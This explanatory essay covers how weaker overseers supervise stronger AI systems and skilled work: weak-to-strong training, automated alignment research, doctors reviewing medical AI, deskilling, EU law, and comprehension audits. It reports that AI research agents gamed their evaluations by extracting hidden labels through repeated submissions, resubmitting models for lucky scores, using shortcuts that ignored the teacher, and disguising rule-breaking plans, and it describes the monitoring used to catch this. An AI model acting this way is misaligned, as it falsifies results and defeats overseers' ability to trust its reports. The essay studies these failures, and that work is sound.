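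In this mathematical model, learning a task means finding the right direction in a space with d dimensions, where d is very large. A student that starts in a random direction has an overlap of only about 1/√d with the right one, or about 0.001 when d is one million. When the number of training examples is proportional to d, noise drowns out such a weak signal, and the student learns almost nothing even from correct labels.

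Pretraining starts the student closer to the right direction. Past a certain threshold, the pull towards the truth is stronger than the pull of the teacher's bias, and the student's error falls. The bound on the error levels off at a value that grows with the square of the teacher's bias, so the error doesn't fall to zero. In simulations, training for too long raised the error back towards the teacher's.

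The proof replaces pretraining with a much simpler procedure that finds the direction in which the data vary most. Yao and colleagues also tested real language models at 471 points during pretraining (154 for Pythia-6.9B and 317 for OLMo-7B). They trained these students on smaller models' labels for which chatbot replies were more helpful or less harmful. Students from early in pretraining couldn't beat their teachers, but later ones could, and the improvement eventually levelled off. The tests covered only these two kinds of judgment, so the pattern might differ for mathematics or code.

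This limits what weak-to-strong training can do for the family doctor. If a model has already learned from other sources what a diseased retina looks like, her unreliable labels might be enough to get it to use that knowledge. If it hasn't, it has only her labels to learn from, and it will probably learn to miss what she misses.

### Are people like small models?

One objection to these experiments, which Burns and colleagues raise themselves, is that a small model is a poor substitute for a person. AI systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing and are good at predicting what people will say, so a future model trained on human labels might learn to give the answer a person would give, even when it could have given a better one. The large models in the experiments had no similar training in predicting small models, so the small models' mistakes may have been unusually hard for them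 to copy.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" cautions that the right answers may have been too easy to bring out, because the large models had probably read people discussing similar questions. Models would have no such discussions to learn from for tasks that no human can do.

To address the second worry, the researchers had AlexNet, an early image classifier, label pictures for a stronger "student" model that had learned only from unlabelled images. The student still did much better than AlexNet. For the first worry, they ran early experiments with teachers that made different kinds of mistakes. Students improved more on their teachers when the mistakes were harder to imitate, but rewarding students for confidence could help even when the mistakes were easy to imitate. They also suggested having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest models. More generally, they reply that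 people in earlier experiments supervised models weaker than themselves, so using a weak model to supervise a strong one is at least a step closer to the real problem, and other researchers can improve on it.

The reply shows that a student model can surpass its teacher, but not how far it would surpass a human teacher. People often make the same mistakes, as the regulator and the county court judge did in *Mazur*, and shared mistakes are the kind a student can learn. A person who is right 80% of the time may therefore be a worse teacher than a small model with the same accuracy.

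But a person can look things up, skip the examples she isn't sure about, or listen to a debate before choosing a label. She could also give advice instead of labels. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a weak model as a critic, which only has to suggest a revision that doesn't mislead the stronger model and doesn't have to find the right answer itself.

### Nine agents and a score

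By 2026 researchers could also hand the study of weak-to-strong training to AI. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues assigned this research to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. The Qwen models' task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies.

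Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000.

Each agent had its own workspace and could share results and code with the others. To test an idea, an agent trained the student and sent the student's answers to a separate server, which held the correct labels and returned a PGR. The researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score. The agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed series of steps.

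The comparison is a little unfair to the humans, who tuned existing methods and had much less time. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in about 112 hours. But an agent cost about $22 an hour, and a large part of the agents' advantage is that one can buy so many hours of research at that price.

Several of the agents' methods used the student's knowledge to decide when to trust the teacher. One, which scored 0.75, kept only half of the training examples. It favoured those whose labels matched the labels of similar examples, and it measured similarity using the student's internal representations. Another, which scored 0.93, rewarded the student for picking the same reply when the order of the two replies was swapped. The researchers could understand these methods, and checked them in far less time than they would have needed to invent them.

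Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports tests of the two best methods on other tasks. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on coding. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before any training, which were poor for code.

The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' "most effective method", but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so it is unknown how the 0.97 method would have done. One test of one method doesn't establish that the results had "vanished in production", as The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported, especially as the researchers had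 tried only a simple way of getting the model's own preferences. The researchers do accept that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they work with.

### Ways to cheat without seeing the answers

The agents also raised their scores without solving the problem. In mathematics, the student had to judge whether answers were right. One agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, and had the student choose that one and ignore its teacher. In coding, where the student had to judge whether programs worked, agents wrote tests and ran the programs, which is a sensible way to check a program but doesn't show how to learn from a weak teacher.

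Agents also worked out which AI model had written each program, because some models' programs were right more often. Another trick was to train the student many times from different random starting points, keep the version that happened to perform best, and use it to train the next one.

The agents even extracted correct labels from the server. If an agent isn't sure about question 17, for example, it can submit a full set of answers with "A" for that question, then the same set with "B". The set that gets the higher PGR has the right answer. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about.

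None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. They tried to block them, but the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Testing methods on harder questions of the same type didn't reliably expose the tricks either, because some worked on those questions too.

Anthropic detected and disqualified the cheating entries, and recommends that people inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers. Reading the method can be enough to detect cheating, because someone who sees that the student always picks the most common answer knows that its choice doesn't depend on the teacher. The team also ran the main contest on chat replies, where cheating was harder, and used mathematics and coding only to test finished methods.

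The results on those two tasks are better evidence than the 0.97. The agents could submit as often as they liked, so the test questions had in effect become practice questions.

### From one score to ten problems

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a broader job in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models, including deception, revealing private information, and agreeing with users who are wrong. Three to five public benchmarks measured each kind, and a method got credit only if it improved results on all of them. The agents weren't allowed to train the small models on a stronger model's answers, and the researchers rejected methods that damaged general abilities.

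The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, according to Anthropic. They also helped on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the problems, the researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so some of it was luck.

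In the test closest to weak-to-strong training, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This result is less impressive than it looks because the agent was trying to improve its score on Petri, an automated audit, throughout. In the main experiments, the researchers kept Petri for the final test. The two models also scored 156 and 158 on a general index of AI capabilities, so the test provides little evidence about larger capability gaps.

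This time the researchers had another copy of Opus 4.8 check the records of all 1,601 attempts for cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents had copied a benchmark's format into their training data or disguised a plan that broke the rules. Only one cheating entry, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its problem.

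The true rate could be higher, because the monitor could find only what it recognised as cheating. It was helped by access to the agents' reasoning, where they often described what they were doing. One agent called resubmission "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Anthropic warns that this kind of monitoring may not work as well on future models.

### When nobody has the answers

The April experiment involved weak oversight at two levels. A small model taught a larger one, and a few researchers oversaw agents that were better than them at this research. A rule requiring a competent overseer would have stopped the researchers from delegating the work, because their own best score was 0.23. They could still delegate it because a server could compare the larger model's answers with correct ones, though they also had to catch the agents cheating.

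Weak-to-strong training is meant for tasks where nobody has correct answers, but calculating the performance gap recovered (PGR) requires them. Researchers need correct labels both to train the strong model that sets the ceiling and to score every model's answers. So they can measure how well the method works only on tasks where they could have trained the strong model on correct labels instead.

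The August study has a similar limit. An early version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a fix worked. The later version dropped this phrase and removed "Reliably" from the title. Both changes were right, because people had chosen the benchmarks and language models graded some of the answers. The method also needs an existing benchmark, so it can't be used on problems that nobody has noticed yet.

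*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding how far the results of an honesty test on a small model apply to a much larger one. If people train agents by approving or rejecting their work on such tasks, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice. Agents may also come to design the measures that other agents try to score well on, and a flaw in a measure would then affect all the research that relied on it.

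Some checks can find a model's errors without the correct answers. If a model prefers the first of two replies, and still prefers the first after they are swapped, at least one of its choices was wrong. Several of the agents' methods used this fact. But a model can pass this check while being consistently wrong, like the teacher that takes every sarcastic review literally.

Another approach is to practise on questions that experts can answer but the overseer can't. For example, family doctors could label retinal photographs, a model could learn from their labels, and eye specialists could then grade the model. Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments of this kind, and also suggest using research problems whose solutions appeared after the model's training data ended. If student models kept surpassing their teachers on many such tasks, overseers would have more reason to trust them on tasks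 that no expert can grade. Anthropic similarly hopes that methods found on tasks with a clear score could help train agents to evaluate work without one.

This would still mean trusting a method on one kind of task because it worked on another. People's mistakes may be most systematic on the tasks that no expert can grade, or the student model may have learned least about those tasks from human writing. Either would make the student more likely to copy its teacher.

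Sometimes the correct answers become known later. A clinic with no access to specialists could wait a few years to see which of its patients lost their sight. Waiting would give it much better labels, but some patients would go blind in the meantime. Bowkis and colleagues similarly worry that researchers who wrongly conclude that a dangerous AI system is safe may find out only after releasing it.

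## Doctors signing off on the work of AI systems

If a clinic can't wait years to learn whether its AI was right, it can have a doctor review the AI's work before anyone acts on it. In a trial that Google published in 2025, an AI system interviewed patients and drafted a plan for each, and a doctor had to approve every plan. In Utah, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions since January 2026. Doctors review every renewal at first but are meant to review fewer later.

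### Google's AMIE under review

AMIE is a Google chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and works out what might be wrong. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a restricted version, g-AMIE, that may not give patients a diagnosis or treatment plan. A second AI agent screens each reply and rewrites any that contains such advice. For example, when a patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE answered that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities.

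Once it has enough information, g-AMIE writes a medical note with likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A doctor later reads these alongside the full conversation, edits them, and either approves the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

The trial used 60 invented cases. Actors played each case three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers, like g-AMIE, had to avoid giving advice. Twenty doctors with more experience then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and a separate group of doctors graded the results.

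The first diagnosis on g-AMIE's list was right in 81.7% of cases, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the doctors. g-AMIE also asked about more of the warning signs on the examiners' lists, though it missed about a third of them. Vedadi and colleagues, who all work for Google's parent company, warn against treating these results as a ranking. Doctors don't normally interview patients by text without sharing their opinions, and these doctors had no training in it.

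### What the reviewing doctors changed

The reviewers approved g-AMIE's message, sometimes after editing it, in 56 of the 60 cases. They often shortened its notes, which were much longer than those written by humans. They also added urgent referrals and corrected details that g-AMIE had got wrong. In one case g-AMIE overlooked pain in a patient's upper right abdomen, and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

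But the reviewers rarely improved g-AMIE's diagnoses. The graders judged that the reviewers' edits made the diagnoses better in 4 cases, worse in 13, and no different in the other 43. The same reviewers improved the early-career doctors' diagnoses in 12 cases. Their edits to g-AMIE's plans tended to improve the follow-up arrangements but worsen the choice of tests.

Some of this may be a statistical effect, since a good list of diagnoses has more room to get worse than better. The graders and the reviewers may also have disagreed about what a good note looks like. The reviewers had no training in this kind of oversight, and some complained that they couldn't contact the patient directly. They might have done better with training and direct contact. Still, the trial gives little reason to think a doctor's review makes this system's diagnoses more accurate.

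Review did save time. It took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

Every reviewer could have interviewed the patient and made the diagnosis, so the arrangement would satisfy a competence rule. In practice, the arrangement relies instead on their ability to check the note against the conversation and to step in by changing the plan or seeing the patient. The clinic that buys the system, not the reviewing doctor, has to be able to choose a reliable one.

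### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Doctronic's system does a narrower job, renewing existing prescriptions. A patient proves her identity and photographs the label on her pill bottle. The software checks a national network for a more recent version of the prescription. It then asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether she has side effects, allergies, other medicines or overdue blood tests. It either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes her to a doctor. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. The drugs it may renew range from vitamin D to blood thinners.

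The rules for reviewing its work are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. After the first 1,250 patients, doctors will still review renewals, but only a small share of them. The table compares what doctors are required to do at each stage with what they were required to do in Google's trial.

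| Arrangement | What a doctor reviews | What the doctor must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | Every case, before the patient gets advice | Check the work and step in |
| Doctronic, first 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Check the work and step in |
| Doctronic, next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, after the software has issued it | Check the work and step in, perhaps after the patient has taken the drug |
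| Doctronic, later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus cases passed to a doctor | Check a sample and step in when someone raises a problem |

Any family doctor can renew a prescription, so the reviewers are also able to do the task themselves. In the last stage this ability will matter much less, because at least 90% of renewals will happen without a doctor looking at them. Patients will then depend mainly on whether Doctronic and the state were right to choose this system.

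Press accounts of the stages differ. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would be stricter than reviewing 250 patients overall. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second stage. That would be much looser than the agreement, which requires doctors to review all of them.

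Even the agreement's version gives limited assurance about rare errors. If doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious mistake, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 84, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 1,250 without a mistake, that upper limit falls to about 1 in 400. Both figures assume the doctors would notice any serious mistake they saw. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure at each stage, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but doesn't set the scores it needs to reach the next stage.

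### Who answers for a bad renewal

The agreement leaves injured patients free to sue Doctronic, though it is less clear whether they would win. The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it, but the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

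Each renewal still carries a prescriber's name, but Utah's licensing division agreed not to discipline a prescriber who does nothing except lend that name, a role that requires none of the four abilities. Competence rules exist partly to stop doctors from letting others use their licences in this way, although here the patient and the pharmacist both know that an AI handled the renewal.

The protection covers only prescribers who have no direct contact with the patient or other health care providers. A prescriber who phones a patient about a worrying answer could lose that protection. American surgeons have a similar reason not to comment on the anaesthetic.

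### What has happened since

Neither state nor federal law technically lets an AI program handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). But Utah waived its requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

Utah's medical board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep renewing drugs without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a doctor reviewed every renewal. This was a good answer for the first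 stage, but in the second stage doctors will review each renewal only after the software has issued it, and in the third they will never see most renewals.

Fierce Healthcare reported the first five months of results, which came from Doctronic's own doctors and a small number of cases. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. If the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time. Doctors thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew.

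At these rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals, including about 22 that neither doctor approved, and 280 refusals, including about 87 that a doctor would call unnecessary. The system's mistakes so far are mostly false rejections, which take up patients' time but are fairly safe. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company can tune the system to approve more. That could also increase false acceptances, and the earlier agreement rates would no longer apply to the system in use.

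High agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks because the doctors judged each renewal on information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a patient's new dizziness, the doctor might approve the renewal too, and the case would count as agreement. The American College of Physicians wrote to the board's chair that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently. It added that a refill request can be a chance to spot a condition that is getting worse.

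One remedy is to give the software and its reviewers more information. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should depend on access to patients' existing health records. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists changes to the pilot that include better record requirements, clearer liability terms and the removal of one drug. It also says that an outside evaluation has begun and that reviewers agree with the AI about as often as they do with each other.

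About three months in, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, and the state didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits. Seven months in, Doctronic was still in the first stage. The agreement was due to expire in October 2026 unless the state extended it by up to a year.

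Utah has started similar pilots with other companies. One of them, Legion Health, must pass a patient to a human clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, pregnancy or signs of mania, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) also lists pilots with Nolla and August AI, and reports that two of the state's large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

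### AI alone, doctors alone and doctors with AI

Doctronic's doctors see the AI's recommendation before they give their own, so their agreement doesn't show what they would have decided without it. Controlled trials can test this by comparing the decisions of doctors who see the recommendation with those of doctors who don't.

The best-known early trial is now dated because it tested GPT-4. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave written cases to 50 doctors. Access to GPT-4 hardly helped. Doctors who could use it had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who couldn't, even though GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

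Clinicians benefited more from working with AI in a later trial. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had 70 clinicians work with a system that compared their diagnosis with its own and pointed out where the two differed. Clinicians scored 75% with ordinary resources, 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, and 82% when they gave theirs first. The AI alone scored 90%, though its lead over the clinicians who used it could be due to chance.

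These averages depend on the AI usually being right. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested what happens when it isn't. In the study, 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3%, while the others scored 84.9%. All 44 had taken a course on using AI and were free to ignore the advice.

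An April 2026 study in *Science* compared AI and doctors on real emergency patients, using only the patients' records. Given the records available when 76 patients had just arrived, OpenAI's o1 model gave the right diagnosis or one very close to it in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two experienced doctors.

Google also tested AMIE on real patients who had booked urgent appointments at a primary care clinic, in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026). AMIE interviewed each patient while a doctor watched live and could stop the conversation. Its list of possible diagnoses included the eventual one in 90% of cases. Graders rated its diagnoses about as good as those of the patients' own doctors, but found the doctors' plans more practical and better value for money. A doctor who sees patients in a clinic every day knows which tests the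 clinic can arrange that week, information AMIE didn't have.

None of these trials found that doctors with AI diagnosed better than AI alone. Most used written cases, so the doctors couldn't examine the patient or notice that she looked frightened. But the trials also used models older than today's best, so the gap between AI alone and doctors with AI may have grown on written cases.

### Losing the skill to oversee

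Doctors who use AI for a task may also get worse at doing it without AI. The most cited evidence is from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can draw a box around a suspicious growth on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then did some colonoscopies with it and some without. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors were all experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

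Before the change, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. Chance alone would rarely produce a drop of six percentage points in samples of this size, and the drop remained after adjusting for differences such as patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, however, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier, more tired doctors might miss more growths whether or not they had got used to AI. Even with AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without AI before it was introduced, so either the AI was little help or the later patients and working conditions were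 different.

Three months is also a short time for someone to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have lost the habit of searching the whole screen because they expected a box to appear. That would be no better for patients, but a habit may be easier to recover than a skill.

A newer experiment, Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), avoids some of these problems by randomly assigning who could use AI, though it studied programmers rather than doctors. In it, 52 software developers completed tasks with a programming library they had never used. Those with an AI assistant later scored 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those without. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had it write the code. The result suggests a risk for young doctors in particular, because trainees who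 always work with AI may never acquire the skills that experienced endoscopists already have and could lose.

Delegating a task can take away the skill that qualified a doctor to delegate it, which is a serious problem for a competence rule. Suppose a doctor is allowed to hand retinal photographs to an AI because she reads them well herself. After five years of accepting its readings, she may no longer read them well enough to satisfy the rule. She wouldn't notice the decline in her daily work, since the AI's readings would look as good as ever. If every doctor in the region has done the same, the clinic can't solve the problem by finding another overseer.

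### Keeping overseers in practice

The obvious remedy is for doctors to do some of the work without AI. Pilots have had the same problem for much longer, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often.

The Polish study is a reason to doubt that this would be enough. After the centres introduced AI, their doctors still did 47% of colonoscopies without it. If the drop in detection was a loss of skill, that much unaided practice did not prevent it. But tiredness or a change in patients may have caused the drop, in which case we can learn little from the study about how much practice doctors need.

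When the AI is better than the doctor, practising without it on real patients can also harm them, because the doctor may miss an adenoma that the AI would have found. Doctors can avoid this by practising on recorded procedures or old photographs whose correct answers are known. The clinic could use the same material to test whether they can still oversee the system. These simulated cases work well for reading images, but they can't reproduce everything, since finding an adenoma also depends on how the doctor handles the camera.

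Doctors can also write down their own answer before they see the AI's. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians who answered first did about as well as those who saw the AI's opinion first, which suggests that answering first needn't reduce accuracy much. But a doctor who works out every case herself before looking at the AI's answer saves no work by using it, so clinics would probably ask doctors to answer first only in a sample of cases.

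All of these remedies preserve a skill the doctor once had, so they don't help a family doctor who never learned to read retinal images.

### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include many medical devices that use AI, as well as systems that decide which emergency patients to treat first.

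Article 14 is mainly about design. Companies must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is going wrong
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
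- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Article 26(2) requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them in that work.

The Act therefore requires overseers to be able to check and step in. It doesn't say that they must be able to do the task themselves, so "necessary competence" could mean much less than it does in Ontario's rule for doctors. A family doctor might qualify to oversee retinal software if she understood its error rates, recognised unusable photographs and knew when to send a patient to a specialist. But she would struggle to interpret a reading "correctly" if that means knowing whether the reading is right. For one use, identifying people from biometric data such as faces, the Act generally requires two competent people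 to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for most high-risk uses and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Neither article tells hospitals how to find out whether an overseer is still competent. An endoscopist might have qualified ten years ago and used AI in every procedure since. She would have training and authority, and might have taken a course on automation bias, but the hospital would have to test her without the AI to know whether she could still catch its mistakes.

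## AI research that people may no longer be able to follow

AI companies have much the same problem as the hospital, because their researchers now delegate a large share of their work to AI. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The share was in the low single digits until early 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

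The filing also says that engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Lines of code overstate productivity, as Anthropic has warned. AP (2026) reported that the company develops its AI systems only about twice as fast as a year ago, so the amount of code to check has probably grown much faster than the research. METR, an outside evaluator, made the twofold estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, so others can't easily check their conclusion.

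Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

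IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic measured how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The company took about 15,000 model development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude looked into how staff and AI carried out each kind of task. A separate Claude model then rated each kind on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The estimate of Claude's role was therefore produced by Claude itself. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures.

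All of this work has a human supervisor, but the supervisor may not have read much of it. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. One Anthropic employee said that on some days everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

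### An oral exam for researchers

A rule like Ontario's wouldn't help much here. Many of these engineers could write the code themselves, given time, so the rule would allow them to delegate it. They lose track because there is too much code, which can happen long before AI produces anything too difficult for an expert to understand.

In October 2026, Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield proposed a different kind of competence rule in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. A company's staff would have to explain AI-produced work to independent auditors, and the company would have to stop developing anything its staff couldn't explain.

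An audit covers one piece of work, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. The people who directed the work and accepted its results have to answer for all of it, even if hundreds of agents did it. They answer as a team, so each important aspect must be understood by at least one of them. If the person who understood a system leaves, the colleagues who keep building on it get a fixed time to learn it, with two months suggested for important systems.

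The auditors need the same level of expertise as the people they examine. They study the work without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that the team has little time to cram. During the meeting, which might last up to ninety minutes, team members may use AI to find and display files but not to analyse them or answer questions. They must also say when an answer depends on something they learned after finishing the work.

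Staff need to thoroughly understand how the system is designed, how the code behaves, and why they made the decisions they did. They also need to be familiar with the main findings and how they analysed the results. The industry can't yet explain very well why trained models behave as they do, and staff don't have to explain it any better.

The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. A team that poorly understands a minor part of the work usually gets a conditional pass and a deadline to fix the problem. A team fails if it has a single critical gap in its understanding or gives a pattern of weak answers about something important. The company must then pause the release of every system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until staff can show that they understand it. If a team keeps failing, it loses permission to release anything and the company has to withdraw the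 affected releases. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. The results don't count against anyone in performance reviews.

### Passing with bad science

Two invented cases, drafted by Claude and edited by the researchers, show how the grading would work. In the first, a team has built software that tries many training settings, scores the resulting models and automatically passes on the best one. AI agents wrote about 70% of it. The team's leader explains the design well. When an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, the leader says the software leaves it out of the ranking. A colleague then checks the code and finds that it fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. A run that crashed could therefore beat one that finished, and nobody in the room knows whether this has happened.

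The team fails even though human colleagues reviewed every change and all the automatic checks passed. A questionnaire probably wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the leader's first answers were good.

In the second case, an engineer notices a six-point swing in a model's score on one test. She reruns the test on another machine, gets a normal result and reports that one. She doesn't know what caused the swing and admits she can't justify leaving out the first result. She passes because she understands what she did and what she doesn't know, and the auditors only recommend more rigour.

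This is a reasonable way to grade understanding, and it rewards people for admitting gaps. But it means a company could pass every audit and still release a model based on a badly run test.

### How the audits compare with other competence rules

Comprehension audits require less of the delegator than Ontario does, since nobody has to be able to do the work. The researchers who ran the April experiment in weak-to-strong training would probably have passed, because they understood the winning methods that the agents had found. The closest professional rule is the English one that solicitors should have enough expertise to understand the work they supervise. The main difference is that the auditors would test understanding of a particular piece of work, whereas a solicitor's regulator usually finds out that it was lacking after something has gone wrong.

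Requiring people to understand a result isn't always appropriate. If OpenAI's staff couldn't explain the company's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an audit that required them to would hold back a result that Lean had already shown to be correct. But most AI research can't be checked in Lean, so it matters more whether somebody understands it.

Staff could also pass without understanding a system if they learned about it from the AI that built it, like the divorce lawyer who studied patents with a chatbot. The auditors may also use AI to prepare, so everyone could come to the meeting with the same mistaken idea. Somebody has to look at the code itself, as the colleague did in the first case.

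### Costs and objections

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or two auditors working full time for about three months, and about 150 hours of staff time. The estimate excludes the auditors' training and access. If one piece of work in ten would fail an audit, 22 random audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. If one in twenty would fail, it would take 45 audits to have the same chance. The audits could therefore show that people had widely lost track of their work, but they could easily miss the most important misunderstanding.

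That is a small amount for a company with 30,000 agents. The estimate leaves out a larger burden, the time staff would need to understand the agents' work before approving it. If reading everything takes half the week, the company would have to give up some of the speed that AI provides.

It isn't certain how far understanding has declined. Researchers who looked at public code from 224 organisations found that people still reviewed about 80% of the changes with no detected AI use, the same share as in early 2024. But by June 2026 reviewers were writing 54% fewer comments per thousand lines on those changes. For changes that did involve AI, comments were 64% below the early 2024 level. Reviewers may be paying less attention, or the code may need fewer comments. The pattern may also differ in companies' private code.

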